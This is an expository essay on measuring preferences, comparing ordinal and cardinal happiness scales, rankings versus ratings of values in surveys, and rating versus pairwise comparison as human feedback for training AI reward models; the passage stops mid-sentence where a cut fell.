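The same method works whenever two normal curves have different standard deviations. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation, we stretch the bottom of the scale instead. Bond and Lang reversed findings in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and unemployment. Nigeria ranked first of 59 countries with the top of the scale stretched and last with the bottom stretched. Uzbekistan stayed between second and eighth place throughout.

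The housing example is less damaging than it looks. The families who moved were less likely to give the lowest answer and more likely to give the highest, so their average is higher whatever increasing numbers we assign to the three answers. The reversal depends on differences among people who all said "very happy", and the only evidence for those differences is the shape of the fitted curve.

Response times might provide better evidence, since someone who says "very happy" without hesitating is probably well above the border. *Time is Knowledge (2024)* develops a way to compare groups' average happiness using response times, without assuming a particular curve.

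### Scores and later actions

In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) defend such scores by showing that they predict what people do. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital by the following year.

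In nine of twelve comparisons, the single score predicted these events better than a set of variables that included income, employment, education and family circumstances. Some margins were small. For moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1 per cent of the variation and the variables explained 8.9 per cent. The margin was larger for changing jobs in Britain, where the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent.

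The chance of leaving also fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, except among British couples. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people seem to sense a reliable numerical scale for their feelings, though nobody knows how.

These results show that the scores contain information, which Bond and Lang never denied. In a 2016 draft of their article, they had already objected that a scale can predict outcomes without being an interval scale. School test scores, for instance, predict wages but are generally regarded as ordinal.

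The nearly straight line is better evidence of equal steps, but that inference depends on how feelings lead to actions. Suppose people report the square root of their true satisfaction, and their chance of quitting falls in proportion to that square root. A graph of quitting against reported satisfaction would then be straight, even though equal steps in the reported score would be unequal steps in true satisfaction.

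### How uneven are the steps?

*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the choice between ordinal and cardinal is too narrow, and that we should ask how close to cardinal the answers are. To measure this, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*) asked 1,127 British and American adults to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to place the eleven answers along a line so that the distances matched how they had understood the scale.

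The measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among people who passed the checks on attention and understanding, the average was 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for small departures from intended equal spacing. About 36 per cent said they wanted the gaps to be equal.

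Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but a scale would also score 0.17 if five of its ten gaps were three times as large as the other five. However, different people stretched different parts of the scale, so much of the unevenness may cancel out in averages.

As a check, they had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights. The unevenness was 0.14. The comparison doesn't rely on people's accounts of how they use a scale, but people may rate happiness differently from height.

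Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Each estimate links wellbeing to something else, such as income or marriage. About 60 per cent would change from positive to negative, or the reverse, under some renumbering of the answers that kept their order. Only about 25 per cent would do so if the renumbering were no more uneven than people's average use of the scale. Almost none of the statistically significant findings that the papers relied on would do so.

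The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. Even plausible renumberings could greatly change how much income would make up for unemployment. Bond and Lang had found something similar for whole economies. With normal curves, one percentage point of unemployment reduced happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. Stretching the top of the scale with a c of only 0.375 made a point of unemployment and a point of inflation equally harmful, and stretching the bottom by the same amount raised the ratio to about 2.1.

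So a government can usually learn from happiness scores that unemployment makes people less happy, but the scores are a much weaker basis for deciding how much inflation to accept to reduce unemployment.

### Asking for ratios directly

Some researchers skip rating scales and ask people how many times as valuable one thing is as another. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere had six researchers compare 15 pieces of research this way. They all came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The pieces ranged from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory.

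If these judgements come from a ratio scale, their ratios should multiply. Misha Yagudin judged one document to be 2 times as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third 2 times as valuable as a fourth. The first should then be 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared them directly, he said 33. Gavin Leech tried hard to be consistent, but two routes through his comparisons between the same pair of documents gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

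The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents but not on how much more valuable one was than another. For one researcher, the most valuable document was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable. For another, it was worth trillions of times as much.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposes a way to measure this inconsistency. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so that

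log(stated ratio of i to j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + σε

Here βᵢ and βⱼ are the logarithms of the two documents' values to the researcher, and ε is random error with a standard deviation of 1. Fitting this equation to all of a person's answers gives the values that best match those answers. The size of the remaining errors, σ, measures inconsistency and would be 0 if every chain of ratios multiplied correctly.

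Five of the six researchers had a σ between 0.86 and 1.04. Yagudin's was 0.87, so a typical answer was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.4. His 400 and 33 come from four separate answers, whose errors add up. With errors of that size, a mismatch at least this large would occur about 15 per cent of the time, so the mismatch is compatible with a single scale that he reports noisily. Leech's σ was 2.22, but it fell to 0.87 when Moss removed four unusual answers.

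Moss advises people not to aim for consistency, because an answer worked out from earlier ones adds no new information. But estimates based on so few noisy answers are very uncertain. For Leech, the plausible value of Shannon's paper ranged from about 135 to 150,000 times that of the document Sempere used as a unit.

Even perfectly consistent answers would not establish the true ratios. Suppose one paper is worth 4 times as much as a second, and the second is worth 9 times as much as a third, so the first is worth 36 times as much as the third. Someone who always reports the square root of the true ratio will answer 2, 3 and 6. Her σ is 0 because 2 × 3 = 6, but all three answers understate the true ratios.

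## Which method predicts attitudes and behaviour better?

People can answer consistently and still reveal little about their values, so researchers also check whether the answers predict anything else. Rokeach thought values guide conduct by competing with each other. If so, rankings should predict attitudes and behaviour better than ratings do. Schwartz thought people rarely notice conflicts between their values, in which case ratings should predict at least as well.

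Early comparisons found little difference. In 1980 Rankin and Grube tried both methods on 296 students, using all 36 of Rokeach's values, and found them about equally reliable and valid. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which reviews the research of that period, notes that students' rankings were slightly more stable over time, but their ratings predicted other things somewhat better. The two methods usually gave a group nearly the same average order. They agreed less about individuals, mainly because people who rate can give several values the same score.

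### Qualities in a child

A larger experiment, in the 1980 General Social Survey, found a deeper difference. The survey asked 1,468 American adults about 13 qualities that a child might have. A random two thirds partially ranked the qualities by picking the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The rest rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

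Alwin and Krosnick (1985) reported in *The measurement of values in surveys* that ranking and rating agreed on the average order of values but not on how individuals' values were related to each other. An earlier version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, covers the 655 parents who ranked the values and the 318 who rated them.

| Quality | Ranked among the top three | Rated extremely important |
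|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Good sense and sound judgement | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Obeys parents | 31.6% | 44.7% |
| Good student | 5.8% | 23.6% |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% |

The correlation between the two average orders was 0.97. But about a quarter of parents rated even the least popular quality extremely important.

In the rankings, the qualities lay along a single dimension, from what sociologists call self-direction (curiosity, responsibility and good judgement) to what they call conformity (obedience, manners and cleanliness). In the ratings, much the same qualities clustered together, but the two clusters had a correlation of 0.68, so parents who cared more about self-direction also seemed to care more about conformity.

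Ranking guarantees some opposition of this kind because each person's ranks have a fixed total. But it doesn't determine which qualities are on opposite sides, and they divided much as sociologists had expected from earlier research.

Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44 per cent of the variation along this dimension in the rankings, but only 27 per cent of the variation in the equivalent contrast between the two clusters of ratings. This favours ranking, although it tests whether people's backgrounds predict their values, not whether their values predict their behaviour.

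### People who rate everything alike

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, blamed people who put little effort into rating. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for accepting something good enough instead of looking for the best. On a rating form, the easiest way to do this is to give everything the same high score. Of the 468 people who rated the 13 qualities, 9.8 per cent gave them all the same score, and another 10.9 per cent gave the same score to all but one or two.

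People with less education distinguished less between the qualities, which fits this explanation. But parents distinguished no more than people without children did, although one would expect them to have thought more about the subject.

Krosnick and Alwin used a statistical model that separates a person's general tendency to give high scores from their views about self-direction and conformity. With this model, the correlation between the two values was −0.12 in the full sample. When they excluded everyone who had given the same score to eight or more qualities, it was −0.47, much closer to the strong opposition found in rankings. The size of education's effect on self-direction also rose from 0.15 to 0.35, while its effect on conformity stayed at about 0.5.

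*A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) tests whether associations between values, and between values and other variables, are the same whether people rate or rank the values. Krosnick and Alwin concluded that ratings give results similar to rankings once respondents who rated the values nearly identically are left out, and that ranking may therefore be the better method.

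However, leaving them out could lower the correlation even if they had answered carefully. Suppose four parents score self-direction and conformity (5, 5), (3, 3), (5, 3) and (3, 5). The correlation is 0, but it becomes −1 if we drop the first two parents for giving equal scores. Krosnick and Alwin checked that the spread of people's scores on each value hadn't changed, but in this example the spread also stays the same while the correlation falls. Their strictest test also dropped more than 42 per cent of the sample.

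The results for education are better evidence, because Krosnick and Alwin had a reason to expect self-direction to be affected more than conformity. Less educated people tend to favour conformity, and they are also more likely to score everything high. Scoring everything high hides their lower regard for self-direction, but only adds to their already high scores for conformity.

### Forcing people to choose

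Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, found that when people give uniform ratings, making them rank does not reveal hidden values. It should if they rate uniformly just to avoid effort. The same people ranked and rated 42 values, gave their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judged whether 74 kinds of behaviour were ethically acceptable.

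The researchers chose in advance 18 pairs of a value and an attitude that ought to be related. They also checked whether people who valued honesty more were less accepting of 18 kinds of dishonest behaviour. Overall, ratings predicted these 36 associations better than rankings did. When the researchers divided participants into three groups by how much each person's ratings varied, the advantage appeared mainly in the groups with low and moderate variation.

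These people may have had no finer distinctions to report, so ranking may have made them invent some. Someone who considers fifteen values supremely important, including honesty, may rank honesty fifteenth. She then looks less committed to it than someone who ranks it fifth on a list of values she cares little about. However, half of the 36 associations involved honesty, so the overall result depends heavily on one value.

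Another problem with having people use both methods on the same occasion is that the first task can influence the second. In a 1975 Israeli study, people gave lower ratings when they had ranked the values first.

### Two months apart

Giving each method to a different group avoids this influence, but it can't show how one person would respond to both. Suppose 60 per cent of one group rank freedom above equality, and 60 per cent of another group rate it higher. Everyone might have given the same answer by either method, or 80 per cent might have changed their answer, half in each direction, leaving the totals the same.

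Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) dealt with both problems in *Two of a kind* by questioning 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel twice, at least two months apart. They asked about 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay, job security and learning new skills. One group ranked the aspects both times, one rated them both times, one ranked then rated, and one rated then ranked. People ranked by picking their first, second and third choices and the least important of the rest, and rated by giving each aspect a score from 1 to 5.

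The researchers then looked for types of people with similar priorities. For rankings, they treated each person's answers as a series of choices, as in the Plackett-Luce model, with a separate set of hidden scores for each type. For ratings, they used the model

ln(P(m) / P(m − 1)) = αₘ + λF + β

The left side is the log-odds that a person gives an aspect a score of m rather than m − 1. αₘ reflects how common each score is, F is the person's general tendency to score high, λ is the weight of that tendency, and β is how much the person's type favours the aspect. Including F separates people's priorities from their overall enthusiasm without subtracting anything from the raw scores.

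Both methods revealed one type of person who favours intrinsic rewards, such as interesting work and responsibility, and another who favours extrinsic rewards, such as pay, security and good hours. The table shows how consistently the model assigned people to these types.

| First task, second task | Intrinsic both times | Extrinsic both times | Switched between these types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, rank | 31.5% | 36.8% | 5.8% |
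| Rate, rate | 16.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Rate, rank | 18.7% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Rank, rate | 19.1% | 26.2% | 3.9% |

Between 42 and 45 per cent of those who changed method stayed intrinsic or stayed extrinsic, compared with 41 per cent of those who rated twice. But those who changed method switched directly between the two types about three times as often. The remaining people belonged to some other type at least once. People who ranked twice stayed in the same type most often, partly because the model sorted rankings into three types and ratings into four.

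The third type in the rankings favoured jobs useful to society or good for family life, but no such type appeared in the ratings. Good pay stood out as the top priority of the extrinsic type only when people ranked. Moors and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to score money above everything else but think it acceptable to put it in their top three. People who ranked were also more likely to choose aspects near the top of the list, but list order had no such effect on ratings.

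The fourth type in the ratings consisted of people who hardly distinguished between the 17 aspects. They made up 13 per cent of the group that rated first and ranked later. When they had to rank, 29 per cent of them fell into the intrinsic type, 45 per cent into the extrinsic type and 27 per cent into the third type, compared with 31, 44 and 25 per cent of the whole group. Moors and colleagues conclude that forcing these people to choose doesn't bias the results.

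That is reassuring for anyone who wants to describe a population. It doesn't show that each of these people had a preference to report. Testing that would require checking whether they gave similar rankings a second time, and no group rated once and then ranked twice. Maio and colleagues found that ratings predicted attitudes better for people who distinguish little between values, and this could still hold, because a ranking can be useless for predicting what such people think even if the group as a whole looks normal.

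### Ratings that begin with a choice

Several researchers have tried to combine the methods. Moors and colleagues note that the marketing researchers McCarty and Shrum found that rankings and ratings gave similar results among people who varied their ratings freely. McCarty and Shrum therefore looked for ways to get more people to vary their ratings. In one version, people ranked the values before rating them. In another, people first picked the most and least important values and then rated them all, much as in Schwartz's survey.

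Both versions spread out people's scores, leaving fewer bunched at the top. Picking the extremes first also made the structure of people's values clearer. In mail surveys of the general public, it strengthened the associations between values and other variables. But in a study across four Western countries, ranking first led college students, though not their parents, to distinguish more between values.

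A different hybrid has people compare two values at a time on a graded scale, so that they report the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The design lets each person skip some pairs, which makes long lists manageable. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) tested this method with questions about liberal democracy. The comparisons took longer than ratings of the same statements, but they were more reliable and fitted expected relationships better.

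These experiments show that a comparison can improve a rating, but they mostly test the hybrids against plain rating, so they don't establish that the hybrids predict better than a full ranking.

### Best-worst scores and behaviour

Best-worst questions use no ratings. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, best-worst answers matched Schwartz's circle of values. The survey also asked people how often they did 20 things, two for each of Schwartz's ten types of value, which gave 200 possible correlations between a value and a behaviour.

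With raw ratings, 111 of these correlations were statistically significant, but 55 of them were between a value and a behaviour that belonged neither to that value nor to its neighbours on the circle. People also reported their behaviour on a five-point scale, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would have scored high on both values and behaviour. A researcher who looked only for the expected correlations would have found many of them and concluded that the ratings worked well.

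Adjusting for each person's average scores reduced the 55 unexpected correlations in the raw ratings to seven, and best-worst scores produced eight. About 140 pairs were not expected to correlate, and chance alone would make about seven of them significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold. So best-worst questions did much better than raw ratings but no better than ratings corrected for people's general use of the scale.

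Other comparisons by Lee, Soutar and colleagues were mixed. *An Examination of the Relationship between Values and Holiday Benefits across Cultures* related values to what people in four countries wanted from a holiday, and found more significant correlations with best-worst scores than with ratings. But *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists’ Activities* found very similar groups of tourists with either method.

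Schwartz, who had preferred ratings, later worked with this team on a best-worst questionnaire. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues used it in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* to test a newer list of 19 values. All previous support for the list had come from a single questionnaire. Three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, supported the theory, so its arrangement of values in a circle doesn't depend on one way of asking. In the third study, the best-worst scores were related as expected to scores from the earlier questionnaire and to people's behaviour.

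### Best-worst questions or a full ranking?

The case for best-worst questions over full rankings is less clear. In three experiments, Liang found that the two methods gave similar preferences, but that best-worst answers were more stable when people repeated the task, even minutes later. Best-worst questions were also better at separating middling items, which people find difficult to rank. However, best-worst questionnaires usually show each item several times, and averaging several answers reduces random error. A fair test would use the same number of judgements per person for each method.

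In Jacoby's survey of five political values, direct ranking took much less work than best-worst choices and predicted people's political identities better. Their rankings explained 34.5 per cent of the variation in which party they identified with, while their best-worst choices from the ten screens explained 22.6 per cent. For how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, the figures were 35.9 and 33.4 per cent. But the ranking came later and fewer people completed it, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

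Asking people for their worst option may be part of the problem. In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues had people pick the best of several options, each with several attributes, and then asked them to pick the worst, pick the next best, or give a full ranking. Respondents preferred ranking and found it the least difficult. People's second choices didn't reflect quite the same preferences as their first, so combining the two can mislead. Huls and colleagues advise against best-worst questions for researchers who want more than a first choice. This advice may not apply to a survey like Schwartz's, though, because their options were more complicated than the names of values.

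### Why the winner depends on the outcome

Krosnick and Alwin's results favour ranking and Maio and colleagues' favour rating, but they tested different kinds of prediction. Suppose Maria rates freedom 7 and equality 6, while her colleague rates them 4 and 3. Both rank freedom first, so both may oppose a law that promotes equality by limiting freedom. But if a charity that promotes equality asks them for money, Maria is more likely to give, and their rankings can't show this.

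The social survey tested a contrast between two groups of qualities, and ranking is designed to capture such contrasts. Maio and colleagues' questions about dishonesty tested how much people cared about a single value. Ratings can predict both kinds of outcome, provided that a respondent's higher scores reflect stronger feelings and not just a tendency to give high scores.

Neither kind of success shows that the scores are a cardinal utility, because correlations change little when the spacing of a scale changes. If we replace the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with their squares, the step from 4 to 5 becomes three times as large as the step from 1 to 2. For five people who each give a different score, the correlation between the original scores and their squares is still 0.98. Both versions would predict attitudes about equally well, so a survey of ordinary size would be unlikely to show which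 spacing was right.

A correlation also doesn't show that people had an order of values before anyone asked. Someone who thinks of herself as conservative may put morality first because she expects conservatives to do so. Jacoby's ranking would then predict her ideology well, even though she had worked out the ranking from her ideology.

The Dutch panel is better evidence that people already have an order of preference before they are asked, because so few respondents switched between the intrinsic and extrinsic types when asked again two months later by a different method. But this evidence concerns broad priorities, such as interesting work over secure work, which may be much more stable than a person's order for all 17 aspects of a job.

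## Ratings and comparisons as training feedback for AI systems

AI developers also have to choose between ranking and rating when they ask people to judge a chatbot's responses. They use these judgements to train the chatbot, so if people favour detail in one format and brevity in the other, the choice of format can affect how the chatbot writes.

The usual way to train AI systems on ratings and comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot writes several responses to each prompt, such as a user's question, and people judge them. Developers then train a reward model to predict the judgements. The reward model is typically a language model altered to produce a single number instead of text. It can score any number of responses that nobody has judged. Developers can have the chatbot write, say, 64 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, or they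 can use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring responses more often.

Comparisons became the usual format after Paul Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017 to train AI systems without a hand-written reward. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, say researchers avoided numerical scores because they expected them to be noisy, inconsistent between raters and tiring to give. Shah and colleagues' experiments on Mechanical Turk support some of these worries, since people were faster at comparing items than at scoring them and usually made fewer errors when comparing.

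### Squared error and logistic loss

Training a reward model means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. If a person gave that response a score of s, the usual loss is the squared error:

(r(x, y) − s)²

If a person instead preferred response y₁ to response y₂, the usual loss is the logistic loss:

−ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

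The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the person made. If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. The loss falls to 0.05 if the preferred response scores 3 points higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly, or correctly by a small margin.

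Training a reward model with squared error treats scores as cardinal. If people score a response 2 and 4 equally often, the model does best by predicting 3, which makes sense only if 3 is halfway between them in quality. Squared error also treats one rater's 4 as equivalent to another's. If a strict rater scores most of the medical answers and a generous one scores most of the poems, the reward model will score medical answers too low relative to poems, and a developer who discards every response scoring below 3 will discard too many medical answers.

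The logistic loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. We could add 100 to every score for one prompt without changing the loss. But the loss assumes that the same curve relates score gaps to choices for every rater and prompt. It also leaves the scores without a meaningful zero, so a developer can't tell from a score alone whether a response is good.

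### The same responses in two formats

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of ratings and pairwise comparisons as feedback for training language models. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rated individual responses from 1 to 7. Separately, they judged which of two responses was better, or whether the two were equal. The researchers then checked whether the ratings implied the same verdict as the direct comparison. The table shows the results for 500 pairs judged by people.

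| | Compared as equal | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4 per cent of the pairs when people judged them and 58 per cent when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. For people, the two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner.

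Even this disagreement may come more from differences between raters than from the formats. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others and found 62.7 per cent agreement, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63 per cent of the time. The check is rough, because the two figures may combine different numbers of judgements, but it gives little sign that changing the format matters more than changing the rater.

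Some raters seemed to look for different things when rating responses than when comparing them. In one case, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the denser one down for not following the instructions. Similarly, people gave different weights to rent and distance when they rated apartments than when they chose between them.

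The researchers also tested whether the feedback format affected the finished system. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few from people. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen responses against those of a stronger model, DaVinci-003.

Bansal and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B without a reward model, with one trained on ratings, and with one trained on comparisons. When people compared responses directly, it won 33.9, 39.2 and 45.1 per cent of the time, respectively. When people rated the responses, the reward model trained on ratings improved the result by 5 points and the one trained on comparisons by 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method does better when judged in its own format, but the evidence for ratings is weak, since their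 lead is only 0.7 points. The reward model trained on comparisons did clearly better in the first test, but it also had more training data, with 46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings.

### Scoring first, then comparing

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used human judgements for training. Raters scored each of two responses on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call the two equal, but they could reject both.

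Here the two formats mostly agreed. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. However, the same people had just scored the responses, so they may have tried to be consistent, and the researchers had removed outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases, so a five-point scale evidently doesn't record some differences that people can see.

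The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also tried two ways to include the strength of each preference, m, which ranges from 1 to 3. One adds a margin, so that the loss is small only if the preferred response's score is higher by well over m. The other multiplies the loss by m, which has the same effect as repeating each comparison m times. The scores below come from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses a higher score.

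| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Logistic loss, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Logistic loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Logistic loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Squared error, then logistic loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best methods for the two formats differed by only 0.3 points, which is too little to favour either format. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the answers. On Bansal and colleagues' account, reward models trained on comparisons should have scored higher on RewardBench, because it consists of comparisons, but they didn't.

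However, "much better" is a rating of the gap between two responses. The only version trained on order alone scored 1.5 points below the one trained on ratings. This is evidence that comparisons can match ratings if people also state how strong their preferences are. Training on both gave the best result, which suggests that the two kinds of answer contain somewhat different information.

The reward models differ more in how developers can use them. Those trained on ratings mostly produce scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response that scores below a chosen threshold. The best one trained partly on comparisons gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65, which are useful only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

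### Two raters who agree about every response

Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons have a flaw that more data can't fix. Suppose a developer has to choose between two language models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model 2 writes the better poem. Maria and a colleague agree on both points. Maria values the better dose answer at 10 units and the better poem at 2, so she prefers model 1 by 8 units. Her colleague values them at 1 and 2, so he prefers model 2 by 1 unit.

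Maria and her colleague will give identical answers whenever we ask them to compare responses to the same prompt. A training method that uses only these answers will therefore choose the same model for both of them, and that model is wrong for one of them. So no such method can find the preferred model for every possible rater.

The proof treats a language model as a collection of lotteries, one for each prompt, because it may give different responses with different probabilities. If a person's preferences among models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, some function r represents them, and the value of a model is

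Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and the sum covers all prompts and responses. The zero point of r can be different for each prompt, but the unit has to be the same for all of them. Comparisons within a prompt reveal the order of its responses, and repeated comparisons may also reveal the relative gaps, but neither shows how a unit on the medical question compares with a unit on the poem.

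The Bradley-Terry model can't supply this common unit, because people may reject an obvious spelling mistake as reliably as they reject dangerous medical advice.

The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. We could find out which of the two models Maria prefers by asking her directly, and her answer would be purely ordinal. Whitfill and Slocum note that this is rarely practical, since a rater might need weeks to decide between two real chatbots.

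We could also measure how much each improvement matters to Maria with smaller questions, such as a choice between getting the better poem for certain and getting the better dose with probability p. She would be indifferent when 10p = 2, or p = 0.2, so the dose matters five times as much to her. Her colleague would take the poem even if p were 1. This method applies the ranking of gambles to prompts and needs no numerical ratings. Whitfill and Slocum's claim that alignment needs cardinal feedback is therefore too strong, although it holds for the comparisons that developers usually collect.

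### Prices for better answers

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and said that it took them 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone. If w is the payment for replacing y with y′, the loss becomes

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

Researchers compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a language model from people's judgements without training a separate reward model. One version used choices and the other used payments. In 401 cases, each version had to favour one of two models that differed on only three prompts. Raters had judged the responses to those prompts and then said which model they preferred overall. The version with payments favoured the model that raters preferred in 90.3 per cent of cases, compared with 83.3 per cent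 for the version with choices.

The two versions disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that the rater had no preference between the models in 12 of these, so both versions counted as correct. In the other 36, payments led to the right model 32 times and choices 4 times. Payments therefore helped a great deal when they changed the result, but they rarely did. The raters priced each difference before judging the models as a whole, so some may have reached their overall judgment by adding up their prices, which would make the payments look more accurate than they are.

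The results were less striking when the researchers trained a language model on the full set of payments. The model favoured the response that people preferred in 51.6 per cent of new pairs, compared with 51.1 per cent after training on choices. Weighting each pair by the stated payment raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. On pairs that differed mainly in style, training on choices did better, with 66.7 per cent compared with 55.6 per cent for payments. This is roughly what one would expect if payments direct training towards the differences that people consider important.

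The distribution of payments is more sharply peaked than a logistic curve. The researchers also argue that this contradicts the Bradley-Terry model, but the model's logistic curve describes how judgements of one pair vary, whereas the payments come from thousands of different pairs. Even if the model were correct, the gaps between responses could have almost any distribution across those pairs.

More seriously, nobody paid anything. The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so an improvement worth $5 matters five times as much as one worth $1. This may be reasonable for small sums, but prices also depend on context. In the experiment with electric shocks, people offered about twice as much when they had twice as much to spend. If a larger budget doubled all of Maria's prices, the dose would still count for five times as much as the poem. But people also offered more to avoid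 a medium shock when the other shocks in the block were weak. If Maria's prices shift in the same way, the weight of a medical error will depend on which other pairs she sees in the same session.

### How well experts and AI judges agree

Several studies from 2026 compare the two formats more directly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 Chinese paintings of three kinds, with five experts for each kind. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on those qualities. The researchers turned each expert's answers in each format into a ranking and measured how well the five experts' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons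 in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

The experts gave each painting one score per quality, but each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons, and combining many judgements reduces noise. The researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when both methods used the same number of judgements. If so, comparing does make experts more consistent with one another, although they could also share a bias.

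The ratings were still useful, because comparisons within one kind of painting can't show whether the best landscape is as good as the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues selected paintings whose scores the experts agreed on and used them as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale. They then used two statistical methods to place the other paintings on the scale from the comparisons. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the fixed points and 0.28 without them. The fixed points make the scale more stable, but they don't show that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

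Developers often use language models as judges, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how reliable they are in each format. A judge's verdict on an AI system depends partly on the prompts and partly on the judge's own taste. More prompts reduce the first source of error but not the second, so the reliability of a single judge can never exceed

V_s / (V_s + V_sj)

where V_s is the variance between systems and V_sj is the variance that arises because different judges favour different systems. When judges compared each system's responses with those of a fixed rival, V_s was 0.0801 and V_sj was 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986. When they scored responses from 0 to 5, the ceiling was between 0.600 and 0.792, depending on the set of prompts.

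The contrast is smaller than it appears from these figures. The panel that gave scores included three judges that Anand added as test cases, one deliberately weak. With the six current judges alone, the ceilings for scores rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. The figure for comparisons comes from only 11 systems, and its margin of error extends down to 0.934. Better instructions also made scores more reliable. On one set of prompts, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when the benchmark's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers replaced a general scale.

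Comparisons also introduced an order bias that single scores can't have. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was only 7.0 points, so a researcher who always shows the new system's response first could find an improvement where there is none. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

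### Grades, ranks and mixtures

Other recent work tries to get more information from each answer. Wang and colleagues chose to give "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the spacing of the grades from the data. Its model divides the possible gaps in reward into intervals, one for each grade, and adds logistic noise.

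Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 3, and "much better" covers anything larger. If the reward model puts a response ahead by 1, the chance that a rater calls it slightly better is

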